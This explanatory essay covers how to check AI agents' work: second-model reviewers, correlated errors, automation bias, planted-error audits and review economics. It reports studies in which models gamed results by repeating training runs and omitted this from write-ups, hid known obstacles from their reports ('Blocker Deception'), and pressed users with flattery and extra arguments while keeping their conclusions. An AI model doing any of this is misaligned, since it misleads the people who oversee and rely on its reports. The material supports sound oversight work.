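An agent usually ends its work with a short report. For the memo, it might report that it extracted 40 figures, converted them all to gigawatt-hours and verified the totals. The model that made the mistake at step 8 also wrote this report, and if it didn't detect the mistake then, it is unlikely to include it now. Agents also leave out things they did detect.

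In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI models could invent a new training method for language models. It compared their results with a method recently published by human researchers that the models had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

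Both models had reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the ones that scored higher by chance. If the scores of ten equally good runs follow a bell curve, the best will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average even though nothing has improved. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its own write-up.

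The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that they did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, which makes the problem hard to catch by checking one sentence at a time. They could not tell how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused. In either case, a reviewer can find the reruns by reading the transcripts. In the memo's trace, she should count how many methods the agent tried for the six missing figures. If it tried five and reported the one that gave the clearest ranking, she needs to see the other four.

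OpenAI's newer models, from November, have a related weakness. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which goes through OpenAI's account of its safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

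In the memo, the obstacle could be a filing that failed to open. If the agent used last year's figure instead, the summary might still refer to "the 40 filings". The reviewer should ask the agent to list everything it couldn't open, find or finish, then follow up on each item. Even if the list is empty, she still needs to check the trace and count the files the agent opened.

She can also ask for a table of each company's original figure, unit, file name and page number instead of the statement "All units verified", which gives her nothing to check. With the table, she can open any filing and compare.

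## Using one model to check another

A person needs two hours and forty minutes to compare the memo's 40 electricity figures with the filings. A second AI model could do it much faster and repeat it after every revision. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes checking one language model with another as a default tool of AI oversight, because models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators.

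*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes research by the company GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI system to fact-check another. In the same research, 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 35% reported customer complaints as a result. These findings are self-reported and don't show how many mistakes the cross-checking prevented.

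### Four arrangements

The value of a second check depends on what the checker sees and how much it has in common with the model that did the work.

| Arrangement | For the memo | What the checker shares with the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model rereads its own work | The agent rechecks the memo in the same session | The model, the context and any mistaken notes in it |
| A fresh copy | A new session of the same model gets the memo and the filings | The model and its weak spots |
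| Another developer's model | A model from a different company gets the memo and the filings | Possibly similar training data and similar weak spots |
| Several models vote | Five models each decide which region leads | The same, and a majority can outvote the one that is right |

Models are often bad at checking their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same error either as their own output or as someone else's. They often corrected the error when it was presented as someone else's but left it when it was presented as their own. The rate of this blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the output cut it by 89.3%. The models could evidently find the errors but often did not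 correct them without that prompt. Those 14 models did not reason before answering, so current models may do better, although Sinha and colleagues also found little benefit from self-verification.

If the old session is part of the problem, a copy of the model in a new session should do better. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* by planting five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then having Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions.

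| What the reviewing session contained | Planted errors caught | Findings that matched a planted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the finished work | 27% | 32% |
| The finished work and the original request | 22% | 27% |
| The full history | 28% | 26% |
| The full history and a first review | 23% | 21% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old one on a score that combines both columns, but it did not reliably beat a single review in the old session. An earlier version of the paper had reported a reliable advantage over the single review, but Song corrected this after excluding a set of results with unverifiable records.

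The low catch rates are partly due to the test's set-up. A scoring program counted a finding only if its location and wording were close enough to those of a planted error, and the fresh session had no sources to consult. A checker with only the memo couldn't have found the 900 terajoules either.

A model that starts its check from the memo may adopt the memo's assumptions. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake* argues that a model given another model's output builds on that output's framing, which creates an "illusion of independent validation". It is a commentary and reports no measurements, but the risk is easy to avoid. The analyst can give the checking model the request and the filings, have it produce its own table, and only then show it the memo.

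### Why unrelated misses matter

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, and together they miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 10%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 20%.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that covers all these cases. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

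p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. A correlation of 0.375 gives the 10% in the example.

| Miss rates of the two checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 10% |
| 20% and 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 20% and 10% | 0.36 | 6% |

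The value 0.36 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family, and 0.26 is the average for pairs from different families. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims. This comparison used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, so the numbers might differ for written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to only 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the share rose slightly. In the table, halving one checker's miss rate helps more than changing families, so a company should choose the most accurate checker it can get before considering who made it.

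Two models can agree on a wrong answer, but asking opposite questions sometimes exposes the mistake. The analyst can ask a checker whether the North uses more electricity than the South and, separately, whether the South uses more than the North. If it answers yes to both, she can tell that at least one answer is wrong without opening a filing. However, passing this test proves little, because a checker that has accepted the 900 will consistently put the North ahead.

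### How far models' errors overlap

The 10% case is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives about 10% in the formula if missed errors are correlated to the same degree.

Kohli also calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

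k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

For nine judges this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The best judge beat the panel on two further sets of questions. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed on these questions. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the best available. But a similar pattern appears on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right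 on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often rejected a correct answer. A person who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed could have found many of those answers.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no method of choosing among their answers, including voting, could score above 94.8%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted only about eight such problems, which shows that pairwise correlations can make a large panel look safer than it is. Because 17 is a small count, the shared failure rate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 3% to 8%.

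Using more capable models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. A model's confidence doesn't expose these errors either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test, GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to science questions, and each repeated them consistently when asked again.

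A company might let a panel of AI judges approve most work and send only close votes to a person. In the main test in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), the panel made 569 errors, of which 199 came on votes close enough for one judge to change the result. A person who saw only those cases would miss the other 370 errors, or 65% of the total. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead proposes identifying approvals where the judges are likely to share a blind spot and checking those against evidence.

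### Whether models favour their own work

A model may rank its own answer first because the answer is good. To separate quality from bias, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank other models give the same answer.

Lack of ability can also look like bias, since a model that cannot solve a problem may not recognise a better solution. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounted for this, models' average preference for their own work almost disappeared on a set of mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 models still preferred their own work.

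The name on a piece of work seems to affect a judge model's score less than the content does. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) put the judge's own name on another model's cybersecurity plan, and scores shifted by 0.0 on average over 108 comparisons. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own output more when they recognised it, even though they were grading against specific criteria. Removing the agent's name from the memo is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent self-preference.

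Epoch AI's November tests also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a good reason not to ask the model that wrote the memo to judge its quality. The bias should matter less for a narrow question, such as which unit appears on page 41 of a filing.

### Checking inside a team of agents

Agents can also check each other while they share a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. When agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 relative to a single agent. A central coordinator that checked the agents' work reduced the factor to 4.4.

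These figures, drawn from the agents' traces, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks, separate agents 37.0% and teams with a coordinator 46.3%.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. A coordinator raised the average score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. It lowered the score from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Extracting figures from 40 filings is more like the financial analysis task, and writing one consistent argument from them is probably more like the planning game.

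Adding reviewers can fail if no agent treats the whole result as its responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it could not do both. A single agent had to choose between these goals itself. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

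With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover it were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, discovery and repair statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

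This is diffusion of responsibility, and the memo's analyst and head of strategy had the same problem when each expected the other to check the filings. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models and not others. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

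Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second task, a news recommender. The experiments also measured how teams traded safety against cost, so applying the results to factual accuracy is an extrapolation. Still, the remedy is easy to copy. One agent can receive the original request, the filings and the finished memo, with instructions to check the work as a whole and permission to reopen any step.

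### The case for model reviewers

A second checker can be worth using even if it misses many of the same errors as the first. In the 10% example, it halves the errors that get through, for the cost of running a model. It can also check all 40 filings when a person has time for only five, and it can read each one in a new session so that a long context doesn't reduce its accuracy.

Teams of AI agents also make fewer errors when the agents check each other. Kim and colleagues report 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, and 31.4% fewer on the financial tasks, where structured numbers made checking easier. Using a coordinator was the most effective way to reduce cases where an agent left out information it had already established. Errors from rounding and unit conversion fell less, from 21–24% to 18%, and one complicated team structure made them more common.

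A model does not have to be very accurate to match human reviewers, who missed nearly half of the wrong answers in Microsoft's trace experiment. People and models also tend to find different things hard, as Kelly and colleagues found. A person and a model may therefore miss fewer of the same errors than two models would, which is the best reason to add a model's check to a person's.

None of these experiments had people and models review the same finished analysis, so they can't show that model reviewers catch errors people miss. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, researchers who used ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those who worked without it. The reviewer should therefore do the most important checks herself before she reads the model's findings.

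### Which checks to hand over

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, ranks ways of verifying research. It puts formal proofs that a computer can check first, followed by runnable programs and physical tests, with a model's opinion in the lowest group. The GPT-5.4 judge in the DELEGATE-52 tests fits this ranking, because it overrated damaged documents that looked intact. A model is therefore more useful as a checker when it returns evidence that a person or a program can verify than when it returns only a verdict.

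| Check | Who decides | What the model should return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does each source exist and contain the claim? | Model, with a person opening the doubtful ones | The file, the page and the exact passage |
| Do the figures follow from the filings? | Model and a program | A new table made from the filings, and the rows that differ |
| Do the text, tables and charts agree? | Model | Each pair of conflicting statements |
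| Did the memo answer the right question? | Person | Other ways to read the request |
| Does the evidence support the recommendation? | Person | The best argument against it |

A model with access to a library catalogue is well suited to checking citations against it, and could have flagged the invented books in Deloitte's report. If the model can't find a source, a person should look for it before anyone calls it invented.

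To recompute the figures, the second model should extract them from the filings without seeing the agent's table. A program can then compare the two sets of figures. If three of the 40 rows differ, the reviewer can settle them in 12 minutes by opening three filings. One of those rows would be the company with 900 terajoules, provided the second model converts that to 250 gigawatt-hours. If both models overlook a heading that gives the unit as megawatt-hours, their rows will match and the program won't flag the error, so the reviewer still needs to compare the regional totals with the official statistics.

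Models are well suited to consistency checks because all the evidence is in the document. A model can detect that the memo's summary gives the South 1,800 gigawatt-hours and the chart 1,750, but it can't tell from the memo alone which figure is right.

The last two checks in the table need information from outside the documents. The head of strategy may care about where customers will expand over the next ten years, which even a perfect ranking of last year's electricity use would not show. She may also know that the largest southern customer is about to move. A model can suggest such possibilities, and she should ask it to, but if it suggests none, that is weak evidence that there are none. In Song's experiment, fresh sessions caught 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the errors about whether the work suited its setting. Better models will probably narrow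 that gap, but someone will still need to tell them what the company wants the plant to achieve.

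## Measuring whether human review works

If a company records only acceptances and rejections, it has no evidence that its reviewers can tell good work from bad. Suppose reviewers approved 196 of the 200 memos an agent wrote for a department last month. The agent may be very good, or the reviewers may not be opening the filings, and the approval rate would be the same either way. Ding and colleagues make this point about research agents, and they regard human oversight as another stage of verification whose own reliability must be established.

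*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this in drug development. It is a framework for validating AI agents, written by people at AstraZeneca, Nvidia and the research-services company IQVIA, among others. A company using it scores an agent's risk before considering any human review. Review then counts as a control, like a limit on which files the agent can open, and the company has to test it along with the rest of the workflow. Under this approach, nobody could call the memo's agent low-risk just because the head of strategy approves its work.

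The test should show the reviewer only what she normally sees. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that a reviewer at the end of the process can reject an implausible recommendation but can't detect an earlier omission that her screen doesn't show. If the approval page contains the ten-page memo without the original units, even a perfect reviewer can't find the 900 terajoules. Ding and colleagues describe a study in which people guided a coding agent using only its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, but it did better once the feedback also drew on the code.

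### How people respond to wrong AI output

Automation bias affects experts working in their own field. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, with a smaller drop from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

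People also follow bad advice from other people. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which the same paper describes, people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it had. Researchers disagree about how much the source matters, but hiding that an agent wrote the memo probably wouldn't be enough to make a reviewer more careful.

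The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. If the head of strategy can approve memos with one click but has to fill in a form to reject one, she will probably reject too few.

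Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles each, all with an intuitive answer that is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong answer to others.

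In the first of three experiments, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could consult it did so on only about half of the puzzles, yet they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. They also reported more confidence than people working alone (77% against 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

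The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers without it. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chatbot. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as significant for anyone who manages people, but the puzzles were very different from professional review. A reviewer can open a filing and see the right unit, whereas the participants could check the chatbot's answers only against their own reasoning.

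The third experiment is more encouraging. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%, and they accepted slightly more of its right ones. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Reviewers of real memos rarely get feedback like this, because nobody knows which of the approved memos were wrong.

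Reviewers with doubts often question the model, but this can backfire. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions. GPT-4 first answered these challenges with more statistics supporting its original conclusion. Under further pressure, it apologised, complimented the user and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. If the user still objected, it drew on a wider range of arguments.

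Downes replies that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a model asked to validate its answer responds much as a person would. These are fair objections, and Walsh's article doesn't give the number of consultants who changed their minds. The researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat is still sound.

### Whether a reviewer improves on the model

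A reviewer who catches errors can still make the work worse overall by changing things that were right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then questioned a 2023 OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right, and then gave a final answer. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

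Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. If they had accepted the model's direct answers, they would have scored 75%. The approximate counts in the table are derived from the reported results.

| | Model's direct answer was right | Model's direct answer was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant's final answer was right | 473 | 72 |
| Participant's final answer was wrong | 103 | 120 |

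Participants avoided 72 of the model's 192 mistakes (38%), but they also got about 103 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Some of the 72 were luck, since in 20 of those conversations the model gave arguments for the right answer, although it had given the wrong one before. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by combining what it told them.

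Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly more than the other half's. In a second experiment, people researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A reviewer of the memo can still have this advantage if she opens the filings or knows which customers plan to move.

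Older research also found that adding a person often doesn't help. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the results, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content, and it beat both when the people were better than the AI. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

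*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources. The trial did not show that doctors using the AI did better than the AI alone. This does not mean that they did worse, but it gives no support to the assumption that a doctor's involvement improves on the AI's diagnosis.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale that randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 models. The tasks took an average of 26 minutes and included revising a report on a company's expansion and evaluating contracts with suppliers. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. Access to AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91.

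Merali then looked only at tasks that needed no outside tools, so that the models could also do them alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade (out of 7) |
| --- | --- |
| People without AI | 3.52 |
| People with AI, all models together | 4.34 |
| Weaker models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Strongest models alone | About 5 to just over 6 |

The grades of models working alone rose by about half a point with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. People using a model got about 4.35 whichever model they used, which was better than a weak model did alone but much worse than one of the strongest models did alone.

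Merali concludes that people lower the quality of the best models' work towards their own level. But the trial can't show that poor reviewing was the cause, because participants used a chatbot for the whole task rather than starting from a finished answer. They wrote their own prompts and may have left out details that the models had when working alone, which would have made the answers worse before anyone edited them.

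Participants may also have used better models to save time instead of improving the work. They finished about 8% faster with each year of model progress. A mathematical model of checking in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) predicts something similar. In it, a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the harm from a missed error lets errors through at the same rate whichever AI she uses, until the AI is so good that she stops checking.

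The trial's payments are evidence against this explanation. Participants earned $30 instead of $15 if their answer was graded five or higher, and the strongest models' unedited answers would usually have earned that bonus. Someone who wanted to finish quickly and earn the most should have submitted the model's answer unchanged. Participants may not have recognised how good the answer was, which would itself be a failure of review.

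The flat line also doesn't rule out a modest improvement. If the 14 groups were equal in size, each had fewer than 40 people, and only some of them did the tasks in this comparison. The models also had far fewer tools than current agents. A company can test whether its own reviewers have this problem by having someone grade the pre-review and post-review versions of a sample of memos without knowing which is which.

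### What surveys of escaped errors can show

Surveys suggest that wrong AI output often gets past whatever checks companies have. More than half of the UK business leaders in GWI's research said they had based a major decision on a wrong or misleading AI insight, but such answers don't measure what share of errors reviewers catch.

People can report only the errors they know about, so a company that audits its decisions may report more errors than one that doesn't. A "yes" could mean one bad decision in ten or one in a thousand, and the figures don't separate human-reviewed output from unreviewed output. Some leaders may blame AI for a decision that failed for other reasons, and others may prefer not to admit a mistake.

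A company can learn more by investigating each error that a client, board member or outside reader reports. It should record who found the error, how long that took, and whether the reviewer had opened the source. In the Deloitte case, an academic found the errors after seven weeks, and the reviewer had apparently not opened the sources. These records won't include errors that no outsider notices, so the company also has to look for errors itself.

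### Workload, boredom and skill

A tired or hurried reviewer is likely to catch less, but more time may not be enough. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The time limit did not reliably change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People with unlimited time followed 74.6% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 72.3% for people with the time limit.

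Boredom is hard to avoid when the agent makes few errors. If one figure in 100 is wrong and each takes four minutes to check, a reviewer will work an average of six hours and forty minutes per error. In Anthropic's tester study, refusals of dangerous commands fell during long sessions, which suggests that attention may not last that long. A department can look for the same pattern by comparing how many errors its reviewers catch early and late in the day.

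Making approval slightly harder may help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports an experiment, with earlier models, in which adding friction to the review of AI-written text increased accuracy without taking much more time. This is compatible with the finding that people correct less when corrections take effort, if the extra effort falls on approving the work and rejecting it stays easy. For example, a reviewer might have to type in the unit printed in the filing before approving a figure, which would be harder to do out of habit than ticking a box marked "checked".

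Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which repeated reliance on AI during endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) seemed to make doctors worse at working without it. This raises concern about people who review analysis, but the evidence is indirect because spotting something on a live image is a different skill from comparing a number with its source.

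Only some lost skills matter for review. An analyst who no longer notices whether a filing uses terajoules or gigawatt-hours can't do her job, but she can still check charts if she has only become slow at building them by hand. A company could have each reviewer extract the figures from ten filings without AI twice a year and track her accuracy. The exercise would also give new staff practice at work they might otherwise see only in finished form.

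### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors and count how many she finds. If she finds 12 out of 20, her catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A colleague who found 15 would have an interval of 53% to 89%, so the two could easily be equally good. If the reviewer found 60 out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%. A department that produces two hundred memos a month could plant 100 errors in ten months by putting one in every twentieth memo, though splitting them among several reviewers would leave fewer for each.

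The average can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose the 20 planted errors include four of each of the five kinds.

| Kind of error | Example planted in the memo | Found (of 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong input | A figure from the previous year's filing | 4 |
| Wrong operation | Megawatt-hours entered as gigawatt-hours | 4 |
| Unsupported claim | A statement about land prices with no source | 2 |
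| Omission | A missing note that six figures are estimates | 1 |
| Poor judgement | A firm recommendation based on a tiny lead | 1 |

This reviewer needs no help with figures, but she should spend more time comparing the memo with the original request. The company should also look at which errors she missed, because a catch rate of 60% is poor if the missed 40% includes every error that would change the recommendation.

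*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people reviewing an AI's judgements. The AI system scored teaching videos from one to five on each of ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, but did not mention the planted errors.

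The experts also rated how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. When a planted error and a sound score were compared at random, the experts agreed more with the sound one about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the AI's feedback reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 points to 0.73. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can use such a system critically, which seems fair. However, the experts' ratings did not fully separate the planted errors from the sound scores, so a company could not rely on these experts to stop every error.

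The researchers planted 34 errors and later discarded eight, because experts disagreed about the right score or because nobody could identify the error from the video alone. A company should likewise have a second person confirm that each planted error is actually wrong and that the reviewer has the information she needs to find it. Otherwise the company may mark her down for missing an error that was debatable or impossible to see.

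Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. If someone changes 250 to 900 only in the finished table, the regional total no longer adds up. When the agent made the mistake itself, every later figure was consistent with it. Whoever plants the error should therefore introduce it at step 8 and rerun the remaining steps. Real errors from the log of past corrections are also good to plant, though reviewers who remember them will find them more easily.

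The department should tell reviewers that it runs these tests, but not which memos contain planted errors. Some test memos should have no planted errors, so the department can measure how often reviewers object to correct work. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and hold back each test memo until the correct version has replaced it, because a planted error that reached the board would do as much damage as a real one. After each test, the reviewer should see what she missed, which is the kind of feedback participants received in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

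### Estimating errors with two reviewers

Planted errors can be used to measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes, but they don't show how many real errors are left in a particular memo. Two reviewers can estimate that number by checking the memo separately and comparing the errors they find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If she finds errors that the first reviewer caught as often as any others, her 10 should be about two thirds of the total. With N as the total number of errors,

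8/12 = 10/N, so N = 12 × 10/8 = 15.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so the estimate is that one remains.

This assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Suppose the memo contains five more errors that neither could find, because both worked from the agent's converted table and never opened the filings. The real total is then 20 and six errors remain, but the estimate is still 15, which is too low. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise. When one checks mainly figures and the other mainly text, their lists overlap very little even if they have found nearly everything.

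The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With seven shared errors the total would be about 17, and with six it would be 20, so the reviewers have to agree on what counts as the same error. If one lists "wrong northern total" and the other lists "900 should be 250", both entries describe the same mistake and count as one shared error.

Planted errors can help reveal blind spots that reviewers share. If both reviewers keep missing the same planted errors, the company should assume that they also miss the same real ones and treat 15 as a minimum. It could also replace one reviewer with a person who works from the filings without seeing the agent's table, or with an AI model, which may miss different errors.

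### Harmful corrections and the cost of checking

A log that contains only useful corrections makes every reviewer look good. Suppose an agent extracts 200 figures from filings, gets 10 wrong, and an auditor later checks them all against the filings.

| What the reviewer did | Figures that were right (190) | Figures that were wrong (10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left the figure alone | 187 | 4 |
| Changed it to the right figure | 0 | 5 |
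| Changed it to a wrong figure | 3 | 1 |

She noticed six of the 10 errors, so her catch rate is 60%. But she replaced one of the six with another wrong figure and introduced three new errors, leaving eight wrong figures instead of 10. The company can calculate this only if it keeps the agent's original version and records the reason for each change. The auditor should also check some of the figures the reviewer left alone, or the four errors in the first row would never be found.

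The comparison must also include time. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. Each draft contains two wrong figures. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. Measuring only time would favor the second analyst, even though her brief still contains both errors.

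Lijo suggests dividing the time a method saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. The method is worthwhile only if each extra error takes less time to put right than the result. Suppose the company shortens its review of each memo from five hours to two, and six more flawed memos in every 100 get through. The break-even point is 3/0.06, or 50 hours per flawed memo. The shorter review saves time if a flawed memo takes 40 hours to put right, but the company should keep the longer one if it takes 400.

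A reviewer also needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI model checking nine figures in briefs that another model had drafted. When he told the checking model that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment included no human reviewers, but a person who believes the agent is almost always right has a similar reason to check less. The department can share the error rate from its log with reviewers.

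The same figures can help a company decide when to stop reviewing a kind of work. In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it goes out. Checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts (5/(600 − 10)) contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the company would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. A department producing 200 memos a month would have to audit every one for almost two months, and start the count again if it switched to a new model.
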